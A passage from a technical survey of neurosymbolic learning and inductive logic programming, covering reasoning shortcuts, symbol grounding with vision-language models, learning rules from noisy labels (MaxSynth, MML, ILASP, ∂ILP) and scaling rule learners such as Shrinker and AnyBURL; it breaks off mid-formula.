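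*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a network must learn to read the digits 0 to 3 from pairs of images, given only that each pair adds up to 3. The network could read every digit d as 3 − d, so that 0 becomes 3 and 1 becomes 2. It would then read a pair showing 1 and 2 as 2 and 1, which still adds up to 3, so it would get every sum right while misreading every digit. One more pair, showing 0 and 1 and labeled with their sum, 1, would rule this out because the network would read it as 3 and 2, which add up to 5.

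Other tasks may lack such a helpful example, and *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that in general it is impossible to identify the correct concepts from the labels alone. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a shortcut can occur depends on four factors, each of which suggests remedies:

| Factor | How it allows a shortcut | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Pedestrian or red light" treats both symbols alike | Add a rule or a second task that treats them differently |
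| Training data | All digit pairs add up to 3 | Add pairs with other sums, or label some of the digits |
| Type of network | A network that sees the whole scene can mix up its objects | Process each object separately |
| Training objective | Only the final answer matters | Also require the network to rebuild its input from the symbols |

Training on the emergency task would help the car, because the correct decision there would be "go" for a red light alone and "stop" for a pedestrian. Rebuilding the input is less reliable. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* describes a network whose symbols produced the right sums and could be used to rebuild the digit images, but stood for the wrong digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which tie each symbol to typical examples of it. For cases where a shortcut may remain, Marconato and colleagues also describe methods meant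 to make the system less certain about ambiguous symbols, for instance by combining several networks.

Labelling some of the symbols directly can have a large effect. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) repeated the card game with different numbers of labelled card images. The ranges cover training sets of 10 to 100 games:

| Labelled card images | Cards recognised | Accuracy of the rules | Winners predicted |
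|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3–10% | 24–30% |
| 52 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the number of games from 10 to 100 barely helped when no cards were labelled, but 10 games were enough once the system had 52 labelled card images. Without labels, the system also got most of the winners wrong, so its failure was not strictly a shortcut. The experiment shows that a few labels can fix grounding, but it doesn't measure how well they remove a shortcut from a system that already predicts the right answers. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective remedies that don't require a lot of labelling is still an open problem.

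### Asking language and vision models for the facts

A general-purpose model can often recognise a symbol from its name, without task-specific training. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) uses such models to learn rules about dangerous situations on airport runways. For the positive examples, a language model extracts facts from incident and accident reports. For the negative examples, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, extracts facts from airport pictures with normal traffic drawn on them. Both models must use predicates from a fixed list chosen by experts, such as `landing_runway` and `holding_on_runway`.

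The system treats these facts as proposals and uses Popper, the ILP system described earlier, to filter them:

1. A program checks whether the extracted facts are valid. If they aren't, the model tries again, up to three attempts in total.
2. The system pairs each report with a normal scene and runs Popper on the pair. If Popper can't find a rule that separates the two, the system discards the pair.
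3. It adds the remaining pairs one at a time, running Popper from scratch on the growing set. It keeps a new pair only if some set of rules still classifies every example correctly, though it may first remove examples from the pair.
4. It deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many positive examples as the best rule.

From 300 reports, the system learned 15 rules. One of them, with simpler variable names, is:

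```
collision(A, B) :- landing_runway(B, R), cross_runway(A, R).
```

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous cases found:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the rules from the reports | 70.4% |
| Popper runs once on all extracted facts | 50.8% |
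| Full system | 94.0% |

The full system raised no false alarms and found 39 of the 44 dangerous cases. With only 10 reports, it found 16. The filtering clearly matters, because running Popper once on the same kind of facts gave much worse rules. The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since that model received no data on normal traffic and dates from 2024.

However, Wang and colleagues wrote the facts for the test scenarios by hand. The 94% therefore measures how good the rules are, not how well the system would detect danger if the models also had to extract the facts during use. In the card game, those two measures differed greatly.

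Popper can only reject facts that conflict with other facts. If the language model always wrote `cross_runway` for aircraft that had stopped just before a runway, the facts might still be consistent, and Popper would then learn a wrong rule from them. The order of the reports also matters, because the system gives priority to pairs it has already accepted over new ones. To limit this, it tries other orders if it has to discard too many pairs.

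The names can also be misleading, since `collision` includes near misses. The facts contain no times, so the rule above can't distinguish an aircraft that crosses just before a landing from one that crosses well before it.

*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) used a vision-language model to estimate how often the symbols in model-written rules were present in the images. An earlier method chose its symbols without seeing the images, and on two data sets they were present less than half the time. Using the images at every stage raised accuracy from 48.0% to 57.3% in one experiment. The vision-language model's own errors could affect the estimates.

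A model can also overlook a symbol that the correct rule needs. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a vision-language model lists the objects, properties and actions in the images, and a search then combines them into a program. The search did worst on the data set where the list matched the true rules least closely. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model proposes whole rules and a logic-based network tests them. The system found valid rules for three sets of handwritten characters after 9 to 19 rounds, but none for pictures of clothing in 20 rounds. The paper suggests this is because clothing is harder to connect with symbolic meanings.

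### Comparing learners on the same images

*V-LoL* turns Michalski's trains into realistic computer-generated images and compares several kinds of learner on them:

- Three neural networks (ResNet18, EfficientNet and a vision transformer) learn directly from images labelled east or west.
- Aleph and Popper receive the true facts about each train.
- Two combined systems use an object detector to extract the facts and pass them to Aleph or Popper.
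- Another combined system, αILP, also starts from detected objects but uses gradient descent to choose among candidate rules.

One set of labels came from a version of Theory X in which a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car or carries a golden vase somewhere ahead of a barrel. The neural networks were 84 to 90% accurate with 1,000 training images and 97 to 99.9% accurate with 8,000. They did much worse on a numerical rule, which requires a car whose position in the train equals both its number of loads and its number of axles. The systems that passed detected facts to Aleph or Popper did better on that rule, but αILP, the best learner on Theory X, failed on it.

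High accuracy doesn't show that a learner has found the right rule, so the researchers also changed the test images. They took westbound trains with a barrel ahead of a vase and swapped the two, which makes the trains eastbound. Then they took eastbound trains that had a vase ahead of a barrel and removed all the roofs, which doesn't change the direction. The table shows accuracy before and after each change:

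| Learner | Loads swapped | Roofs removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85% → 30% | 99% → 29% |
| EfficientNet | 84% → 46% | 100% → 49% |
| Vision transformer | 79% → 49% | 99% → 51% |
| Detector with Aleph | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Detector with Popper | 91% → 11% | 100% → 55% |
| αILP | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Aleph with true facts | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Popper with true facts | 96% → 4% | 100% → 36% |

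The neural networks had evidently learned to rely on roofs and to make little use of the order of the loads. Popper failed too, even with the true facts, so errors in perception can't explain its failure. Popper's rules must have been wrong, and they seem to have left out the order of the loads. A symbolic learner can therefore also find a rule that fits the data for the wrong reasons, but anyone who reads Popper's rule can see whether the loads appear in it.

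The comparison favors the combined systems because their detector learned from images with labels for every car's properties, while the neural networks had labels only for the trains' directions. The detector was also trained on random combinations of properties, but the networks were trained on trains in which some properties tend to occur together. When the researchers tested the networks on random combinations, their accuracy dropped almost to chance.

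Combining a detector with a logic learner also created new problems. On the most complex rule, Popper found a solution with the true facts but got stuck in endless loops with the detector's facts. After training on trains with two to four cars, almost all the learners lost much of their accuracy on trains with seven.

These results date from 2023, and *V-LoL* leaves tests of large vision-language models to future work. It did test whether ChatGPT and Llama 2 could write the rules, and both produced valid Prolog but missed the pattern. Current models are far stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how they would perform. The later SLR benchmark describes the trains in text, so it doesn't test perception.

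### What stays readable

When a network decides whether `closed(c3)` is true, a reader can follow only the steps after that decision, but errors are still easier to locate than with ResNet18, where a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed. If the system classifies a train as eastbound because car 3 is short and closed, but car 3 has no roof in the picture, the detector is at fault. If all the facts match the picture and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the rule.

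Clear names alone don't make a rule legible. Someone who sees a jack of hearts from the standard deck can expect the fact `card(2, jack, hearts)`, but with the Captain America deck the same expectation would be wrong for most cards, even though the rule and the names are the same.

The same problem affects formal proofs about a system. Engineers can prove that a car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but Marconato and colleagues point out that incorrect grounding makes such a proof untrustworthy. The proof is about the network's output, which may not reflect whether anyone is on the road. This is one reason for the objection that hybrid systems lose the benefits of logic.

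A partial solution is to test each predicate separately on labelled examples of the data the system will process in use. For the car, this means checking whether `pedestrian` is true when there is a pedestrian and false when there is only a red light. A few such images would expose the shortcut, which can't be detected from the car's correct decisions, however many there are.

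## Learning from noisy data

Testing each predicate can reveal errors in the facts, but the labels may be wrong too. In the trains example, a label is wrong if someone records a westbound train as eastbound. A fact is wrong if the data contain `short(c3)` but car 3 is long. A fact is missing if car 3 has a roof but nobody recorded `closed(c3)`. Most ILP systems then treat the car as not closed.

Any of these errors can make the correct rule disagree with an example. A learner that accepts only complete and consistent hypotheses must then reject the correct rule, and the original Popper also rules out that rule's generalisations or specialisations.

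When some labels are wrong, a learner that must fit every example may find no solution. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) gave Popper 50 eastbound and 50 westbound trains and flipped 5% of the labels. For each of two target rules, Popper tried up to 200 programs without finding one that fit all the examples.

If the language allows enough clauses, the learner may instead find a program that fits the errors:

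```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), long(C), corrugated(C).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), open(C), u_shaped(C).
```

Suppose only the first clause states a real pattern, and each of the others covers a single mislabelled train. These extra clauses will misclassify any new westbound train that fits them. All three clauses look equally plausible, so a reader would need to know how many examples each one covers. A single wrong label can also lead the lgg to a rule too general to be useful, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a car".

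### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is to allow errors but charge for them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the hypothesis and its exceptions. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, use a simple version:

cost = literals in the rules + false positives + false negatives

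A false positive is a negative example that the rules cover, and a false negative is a positive example that they miss. Suppose four westbound trains are wrongly labeled as positive examples. The rule "has a short closed car" has four literals and misses these four trains, so its score, the number of literals plus the number of errors, is 4 + 4 = 8. Adding a four-literal clause for each train removes the errors but raises the score to 4 + 16 = 20. The learner keeps the short rule because its score is lower. A new four-literal clause lowers the score only if it corrects more than four errors.

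This protects against scattered errors but not systematic ones. If someone wrongly labelled ten trains as eastbound because each had a corrugated car, and no other westbound train had one, a single clause would cover all ten and lower the cost. When the labels come from a neural network that the rules are meant to describe, such a clause is useful because it describes a regular mistake. But the network's scattered mistakes are also part of its behaviour, so leaving them out makes the description shorter but less faithful.

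The cost can also favour rules that are too simple. A program with no clauses classifies every train as westbound, so its cost is the number of eastbound trains. With Michalski's five eastbound trains, its cost is 5, compared with 4 for the correct rule. With only two eastbound trains, its cost would be 2, and the learner would choose it over the correct rule.

Hocquette and colleagues found a similar problem in a task about the scoring rules of a simple game. The labels were all correct, but the program with the smallest sum of literals and training errors had five literals and missed two positive training examples, for a total of 7. It classified 75% of the test examples correctly. Popper, which avoids training errors when possible, found a program with 11 literals that classified all the test examples correctly.

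### How MaxSynth finds the cheapest program

MaxSynth, the solver that Hocquette and colleagues introduced, extends Popper's loop:

1. **Generate.** It proposes programs, starting with the smallest.
2. **Test.** It runs each program on the examples and saves those that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negative ones.
3. **Combine.** It looks for the set of saved programs with the lowest total cost.
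4. **Constrain.** It rules out programs that cannot be part of a cheapest solution.

The third step uses a MaxSAT solver, which assigns true or false to variables so that all hard conditions hold and the total penalty for broken soft conditions is as low as possible. MaxSynth creates one variable for each saved program, which is true if the program is in the solution, and one for each example, which is true if the solution covers it. The hard conditions ensure that an example's variable is true exactly when at least one program in the solution covers that example. The soft conditions add a penalty equal to the program's length for each program in the solution, and a penalty of 1 for each positive example left uncovered and each negative example covered. The total penalty therefore equals the MDL cost.

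For example, suppose the solver has already selected "has a short closed car" and considers another four-literal clause that covers six more positive examples and one negative one. Selecting it adds 4 to the cost for its length and 1 for the false positive, but subtracts 6 because it removes six false negatives. The cost falls by 1, so the solver selects the clause.

Popper's original constraints could rule out the best program here, because that program may cover a negative example. MaxSynth uses weaker constraints based on cost. If "has a long car" covers only three positive examples, any specialisation also covers at most three. A specialisation with four or more literals therefore adds more to the cost than it can remove, so MaxSynth can skip it. On one task with 20% wrong labels, such constraints reduced the number of programs tested from 176,453 to 5,503.

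The combination step leaves out recursive programs because combining one with another program can produce a program that accepts examples neither accepts alone. Suppose one program accepts lists that begin with 1, and another accepts a list if it begins with 0 or if the program accepts the list's remainder. Neither accepts [3, 1], but together they do, since the remainder [1] begins with 1. MaxSynth therefore has to find complete recursive programs in the first step. Hocquette and colleagues prove that if the search finishes, the result has the lowest possible cost.

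### Accuracy with wrong labels

Hocquette and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels in several collections of tasks. The table gives the average accuracy on test examples over ten runs, with 0, 10 and 20% of the labels flipped:

| Task | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in rock, paper, scissors | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 63 / 59% | 100 / 73 / 50% |
| Scores in the game with the 11-literal program | 75 / 65 / 58% | 100 / 76 / 68% | 100 / 85 / 73% |
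| A rule in the puzzle game Zendo | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 64 / 58% | 100 / 65 / 60% |
| A harder Zendo rule | 98 / 96 / 94% | 99 / 81 / 74% | 99 / 82 / 77% |
| Whether a list is sorted | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 64 / 58% | 68 / 63 / 56% |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper in 25 of the 42 combinations of task and noise level, and significantly less accurate in 4. With 30% of labels flipped in rock, paper, scissors, MaxSynth was still over 90% accurate, while Popper and Aleph fell below 55%. Aleph ran with its default score, which ignores clause length, and Hocquette and colleagues acknowledge that tuning Aleph might improve its results.

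The results were less clear on real data about Alzheimer's drugs, where the number of errors is unknown. MaxSynth scored between 63 and 76% and beat Popper on all four tasks, but on toxicity it scored 74% while Aleph reached 83%. MaxSynth looks for short programs, which suits the games and list tasks because they have short, exact answers. The chemistry of a drug may not follow a short, exact rule.

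Wahlig's earlier system, Noisy Popper, also relaxes Popper's constraints and weighs errors against length. It was 100% accurate on both train rules with 5, 10 and 20% of labels flipped, but began to overfit above 30%. It was also much slower than Popper.

To make the comparison fairer, Wahlig then changed Popper to return the best program it had seen if none fit perfectly. Noisy Popper and the modified Popper scored within four percentage points of each other on eight of nine list tasks with 20% of labels flipped. On the ninth, testing whether an item is in a list, Noisy Popper scored 100% and the modified Popper 86%.

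Wahlig's modified Popper scored 100% on sorted lists with 20% noise, but the Popper in Hocquette and colleagues' experiment scored 58%. This is probably mostly because Wahlig's version could return the best imperfect program, while the later version accepted only programs that cover no negative example. Some of MaxSynth's large lead over Popper may therefore come from this strict requirement, which even a simple change can relax.

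### Few or unbalanced examples

The MDL cost works poorly if one label is much more common than the other. With 50 eastbound trains and one westbound train, the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a car" has two literals and one false positive, so it costs 3, while the correct rule costs 4. Without any negative examples, the useless rule costs only 2.

The minimum message length (MML) principle handles such cases better. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, imagine a sender who first describes a hypothesis h and then the examples E, to a receiver who shares the same prior beliefs. The length of the message in bits is:

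C(h, E) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E | h) is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. In their example, the learner must find a rule about the numbers 0 to 9. It knows that 2 and 5 are positive examples and 3 is a negative one, and it considers the rule "the number is prime". The message has these parts:

| Part of the message | Bits |
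|---|---|
| The predicate `prime`, which appears in 4 of the 16 background facts | 2.0 |
| The probabilities that the rule's "yes" and "no" answers are right | 6.5 |
| The number of examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes are the examples | 2.0 |
| Their labels, of which the rule gets two right and one wrong | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The prior gives more weight to predicates that apply more widely, so the learner tends to choose general rules when it has little data. In this example, the prior also assumes that about one answer in ten will be wrong. The learner therefore puts the probability of a correct "yes" at 0.88, even though the rule is right on only two of the three examples.

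The fourth part discourages rules that cover too much. There are four ways to choose three numbers from the four primes, so specifying one takes 2 bits. A rule covering all ten numbers would need 6.9 bits, because there are 120 ways to choose three numbers from ten. A rule that accepts everything can therefore require many bits even if it makes no errors.

To compare the MML and MDL scores themselves, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs per task and selected the best program under each score. They used training sets of 20 and 50 examples and varied the share of positive examples from 0 to 100%. The programs selected using MML were significantly more accurate in 11 of the 12 conditions. With a single training example, MML's advantage averaged 6.8 percentage points.

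They also built a learner that searches for good programs using an approximate MML score. It beat the MDL score by an average of 9.2 points with only positive examples and 25.9 points with only negative examples.

On noisy data, however, Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference between MML and MDL when they gave random labels to 10 to 50% of the training examples. About half of these examples would keep their old label if both labels were equally likely, so the percentages are not comparable with MaxSynth's. The prior for these experiments implied only about one wrong answer in 5,000. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this was too optimistic and suggest that a more carefully chosen prior would help. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well MML would work with a realistic prior about noise.

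### A separate penalty for each example

The MDL cost treats all examples as equally reliable, but a user may know that some labels are more trustworthy than others. ILASP, the logic learner from the card-game experiment, lets the user give each example its own penalty. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) introduced these penalties. ILASP learns programs for answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can express defaults and exceptions. According to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), it minimises the length of the program plus the penalties of all examples the program fails to cover.

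If every penalty is 1, this is close to MaxSynth's cost. Suppose instead that an inspector checked one train's direction and someone guessed another's, so the user sets a penalty of 10 for the first and 3 for the second. A four-literal clause is worth adding if it covers only the first train, but not if it covers only the second. The program must cover any example with an infinite penalty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses ILASP to learn reward machines, which describe the stages of a task for a reinforcement-learning agent. Its finite penalties allow the learner to leave low-confidence examples uncovered in return for simpler rules.

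Penalties help only if they are lower for examples that are more likely to be wrong. The image classifier in the card game was overconfident, so it did not ensure this.

The size of the penalties matters too. In *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026) used a related system, FastLAS2, to find rules that explain the symbols on an Italian region's weather maps. They had 70 days of data for nine places and set the penalty for each uncovered example at 1,000. In the settings they show, each literal adds only 1 or 2 to the total penalty, so even a very long rule that covers only one more example would be worth adding.

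The rules were about 84% accurate on the training data but only 57% on days held out for validation. Santi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the small data set and to detail lost in converting weather data to facts. The high penalty probably contributed, because it favoured rules that explained even odd examples. The rules are also narrow. One applies only to Trieste in summer, and another only to Gorizia in winter. The 56 training days provide an average of just 14 examples for each combination of place and season.

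### Learning rules by gradient descent

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette, offered an earlier solution based on the training method of neural networks. Their system, differentiable ILP or ∂ILP, works as follows:

1. It lists all clauses that fit the user's templates. Each predicate to be learned has a definition of exactly two clauses, so the system gives every possible pair of clauses a weight.
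2. It converts the weights into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ). For example, if there are two pairs with weights 3 and 0, their probabilities are 95% and 5%.
3. It gives each fact a value between 0 and 1 and applies all the pairs for a fixed number of steps, averaging their conclusions according to these probabilities. If a conclusion already has the value x and the next step gives y, its new value is x + y − xy.
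4. It compares the final value p of each example with its label λ, which is 1 or 0, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −[λ log p + (1 − λ) log(1 − p)].

A wrong label increases this loss but doesn't exclude any rule. Suppose the correct rule gives 20 examples values within 0.01 of their true labels, but one example is mislabelled. The average loss is about 0.24, mostly from that example. Assigning 0.5 to every example would give a loss of 0.69, so training still favours the correct rule.

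Evans and Grefenstette moved a share of the examples to the wrong group and measured the mean squared error on test data. An error of 0 is perfect, and giving every example the value 0.5 would yield 0.25:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an edge joins two points in either direction | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Whether an item is in a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
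| Whether one number is less than another | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Whether a path connects two points | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Whether one number comes just before another | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
| Whether one person is another's son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |

The system therefore coped well with 10% wrong labels on most tasks, but at 30% it did no better than always guessing the same label on three of the six. These were also relatively easy tasks. Without noise, all 200 runs succeeded on each of them, while on the hardest of the other tasks only 10% of runs did. The noise experiment did not compare the system with any other learner. Hocquette and colleagues did not run ∂ILP on their own tasks because it was infeasible to list every possible clause in advance.

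Noise can also make ∂ILP's result harder to read. The probabilities may spread over several pairs of clauses, leaving no single program that represents what the system computes. But a clear result doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Evans and Grefenstette point out that if every label in a task about even numbers is wrong, the system will learn a clear rule for odd numbers.

"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data", which introduced ∂ILP, describes the inability to handle errors as the main disadvantage of traditional ILP. Hocquette and colleagues call this criticism unfounded because most ILP systems tolerate some errors. Both are partly right, since earlier systems that can learn from noisy data, such as Aleph, struggle with recursive rules. ∂ILP can learn recursive rules from noisy data, but only small programs whose predicates have at most two arguments.

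### Wrong and missing facts

The experiments with MaxSynth, Noisy Popper, MML and ∂ILP added errors only to the labels. The Alzheimer's and weather data may also contain wrong or missing facts, but in unknown amounts. The card-game experiment did test learning from wrong facts, because the classifier misread many of the cards.

∂ILP can also work with uncertain facts. For a picture of a digit, it might receive the value 0.8 for "this is a 2" and 0.1 for "this is a 4". It learned to tell which of two pictured digits is smaller, even when 70% of the possible pairs of digits never appeared in training. But the classifier that supplied the values was 98% accurate, so the facts were seldom badly wrong.

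None of these experiments tested the effect of removing facts, although missing facts could do more harm than the same percentage of wrong labels. The rule for eastbound trains needs three facts about the same car: that the train has it, that it is short and that it is closed. If each fact has a 10% chance of being missing, independently of the others, at least one is missing for 27% of short closed cars. The rule then misses the train unless another of its cars is short and closed.

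MaxSynth would count each such train as one false negative and might still find the right rule from the other trains. Aleph has an additional problem because it builds clauses from the facts about one positive example at a time. If it starts with a train whose `closed` fact is missing, the clauses it considers for that train won't include the correct one.

Because this rule has no negated literals, missing facts can make it miss an eastbound train but not cover a westbound one. A user who expects many missing facts could therefore give false negatives less weight than false positives. Hocquette and colleagues note that their method extends easily to such weights, but they weight both errors equally in their experiments.

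## Scaling to large data and large models

Most of the data sets so far were small, such as ten trains or 100 short texts. A learning problem can grow in four ways, each with its own difficulty:

- More examples mean more work per candidate clause, because the learner has to test the clause on all of them.
- More background facts make each test slower. If everyone in a database has 100 acquaintances, a body that links three acquaintances in a chain can have a million paths to check for each person.
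- More predicates, variables or literals per clause mean more candidate clauses.
- More clauses in the finished model make it harder to read, even if the learner found them quickly.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a user declares twelve predicates with two arguments and two with one, and allows four variables. Each two-argument predicate gives 4 × 4 = 16 literals and each one-argument predicate gives 4, so there are 12 × 16 + 2 × 4 = 200 possible literals. The number of bodies is the number of ways to choose from these 200:

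| Literals in the body | Possible bodies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,900 |
| 3 | 1,313,400 |
| 4 | 64,684,950 |
| Total | 66,018,450 |

A program that tests 10,000 bodies per second would test them all in just under two hours. But many concepts need more than one clause, and testing all of the about 2.2 quadrillion pairs of these bodies would take the same program almost 7,000 years.

Types and directions rule out many rule bodies, as they did for the trains, but the number left can still be huge. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) counts at least 3,183,545 rules in a language with only eight predicates, four variables and four literals per rule. Since a hypothesis can be any set of these rules, there are at least 2³¹⁸³⁵⁴⁵ hypotheses.

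### Removing pointless rules before the search

Their program, Shrinker, removes rules before the learner looks at any examples. It searches the background knowledge for four kinds of rule that cannot be part of a best hypothesis, whatever the target concept is. For the trains, they could look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example | Why it is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | A car is both short and long | No car can satisfy it |
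| Implication reducible | A car has a peaked roof and is closed | The roof already implies that the car is closed |
| Recall reducible | Car C is followed by D and also by E | Only one car can come next, so D and E are the same |
| Singleton reducible | The train has a car D, which the rule never mentions again | Every train has a car |

Shrinker builds small rules and uses a logic solver to check them against the recorded facts. If no recorded car is both short and long, Shrinker stops Popper from combining the two. Such a pattern may be a coincidence in the data. But if all recorded short cars happened to have two wheels, a learner that prefers short rules would leave out the condition about wheels anyway. Cropper and colleagues prove that Shrinker never removes a hypothesis that is optimal on the training data.

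The tests of Shrinker covered 419 tasks, including trains, games, list functions and Alzheimer's drugs. Shrinker had ten seconds for each task, and Popper had up to an hour. Learning time fell significantly on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and rose on 18, by about a second. The average understates the reduction because Popper alone often ran out of time. With a limit of 24 hours, the time for one game task fell from 6.5 hours to one second, and for another from ten hours to 33 seconds. Rules with an implied literal accounted for most of the reduction.

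Accuracy rose on 15 tasks and fell on 24. Cropper and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a restriction in Popper, which can't use a variable twice in one literal. Popper sometimes works around this by adding a literal, and Shrinker then removes the rule as redundant.

### Joining small rules into big ones

A learner can also build large hypotheses from small parts. Newer versions of Popper do this with a combination step like MaxSynth's. For the language with 200 literals, the learner would test at most 66 million bodies and then solve one selection problem, instead of testing quadrillions of pairs of bodies.

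The same idea can work within a single rule. A train has "a short closed car and a car with a triangle" exactly when it satisfies both halves, so a learner can test each half separately and keep the trains that satisfy both. There are about 55 trillion bodies with eight literals, but if a body splits into two halves of four, each half is among the 66 million. This works only if the halves share nothing but the train, so "short" and "closed" have to stay together because they describe the same car.

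### Sampling rules from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts, such as "Bob lives in London", that each link two things by a relation. These graphs are usually incomplete, so a common task is to fill gaps such as "Einstein was born in ?" by ranking the possible answers.

The rule learner AnyBURL makes no attempt to list all candidate rules. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe a loop that runs until the user's time limit:

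1. **Sample a path.** AnyBURL picks a known fact, such as "Ed speaks Dutch", and follows random links from Ed or from Dutch. One path leads from Ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and from there to its language, Dutch.
2. **Write the path as a rule.** The starting fact becomes the head, and the other links become the body.
3. **Generalise.** AnyBURL replaces names with variables.
4. **Score.** It estimates the rule's confidence, which is the share of cases satisfying the body in which the head is true, and stores the rule if it is good enough.

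In the example, the second and third steps produce these two rules:

```
speaks(ed, dutch) :- lives(ed, netherlands), lang(netherlands, dutch).
speaks(X, Y)      :- lives(X, A), lang(A, Y).
```

Other paths don't lead back to the starting fact. For example, Ed may be married to Lisa, who was born in a certain town. Meilicke and colleagues show that only two new generalisations of this path are useful for prediction. One predicts that anyone married to a person born in that town speaks Dutch, and the other requires only that the spouse was born somewhere. AnyBURL generates such rules directly, without searching through all possible generalisations.

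It also keeps specific rules alongside general ones, because their confidence can differ. For example, "people speak the language of the country they live in" might have a confidence of 0.8, while "people who live in Germany speak German" might have 0.95. Keeping both helps prediction but quickly adds rules, since there can be one for every country.

AnyBURL also requires different variables to stand for different things. Otherwise, some rules would seem more reliable than they are. One example is the rule "X is married to Y if X and B have the same son and B is the spouse of Y". If B could be the same person as X, the rule would often be right simply because X is the spouse of Y.

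### AnyBURL compared with neural embeddings

Most neural methods for this task learn a list of numbers for every entity and relation, and use these lists to score possible facts. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. A correct answer ranked first counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1.

In *Anytime bottom-up rule learning* (2024), to which the team later published a *Correction* (2025), Meilicke and colleagues compare AnyBURL with neural models on four graphs. The table gives AnyBURL's result for the longest learning time on each graph, and the best neural result for which they give a running time:

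| Graph | Training facts | AnyBURL rules | AnyBURL MRR | AnyBURL time | Neural MRR | Neural time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 483,000 | 2.2 million | 0.847 | 10 minutes | 0.848 | Over 10 hours |
| YAGO3-10 | 1.1 million | 4.1 million | 0.565 | 20 minutes | 0.576 | Over 20 hours |
| Wikidata5M | 20.6 million | 4.3 million | 0.353 | 4.8 hours | 0.336 | About 10 days |
| Freebase | 339 million | 3.2 million | 0.711 | 3.4 hours | 0.678 | Over 9 hours |

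AnyBURL was therefore about as good on the two smaller graphs and better on the two larger ones. It also produced useful rules early. After 100 seconds of learning on Freebase, it had 113,000 rules and an MRR of 0.699. AMIE, a rule learner that tries to construct every rule of a given form, did not finish on Freebase within 24 hours.

The running times are only a rough guide, because the methods ran on different hardware and many of the neural times are estimates. AnyBURL needs no graphics processors, but it needed around 900 GB of memory for Freebase. Its lead on the larger graphs may be partly because researchers had done little to tune neural models for them. A separate comparison, *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), also found that AnyBURL outperformed most embedding models.

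Newer neural methods now outperform rule learning on some smaller graphs. On FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k, the rule learner AnyBURL scores about 0.33, while the graph neural network A*Net scores 0.41. Learning how to combine the rules' confidence scores raises the rule-based score to about 0.37, which is better than the standard embeddings but still below A*Net.

By default, AnyBURL scores each answer by the most confident rule that predicts it, so a user can see why Dutch ranked first for Ed by reading one rule. The full model has four million rules, which is too many for a person to read to find out what it would predict in general.

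### A pretrained model that writes rules

All these learners start from scratch on every new task. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) instead trained one neural network, called Neural Rule Inducer, to write rules for data it had never seen. The network learned from millions of artificial tasks with random rules over 6 to 12 true-or-false columns.

The network can transfer to new subjects because it ignores column names and uses 18 statistics about each literal, such as how often it is true of positive and of negative examples. In the table of four trains, "has a short closed car" is true of 100% of eastbound trains and 0% of westbound ones, while "has a long car" is true of 50% of eastbound trains and 100% of westbound ones. The same percentages could describe symptoms or bank customers. But two literals with the same percentages can be true of different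 examples, so the network also processes the examples themselves.

The network then fills eight slots, one for each possible clause. For every literal j, it chooses a value zⱼ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the literal belongs in the clause. If lⱼ is 1 when the literal is true and 0 when it is false, the value of the clause is:

C = ∏ⱼ (1 − zⱼ(1 − lⱼ))

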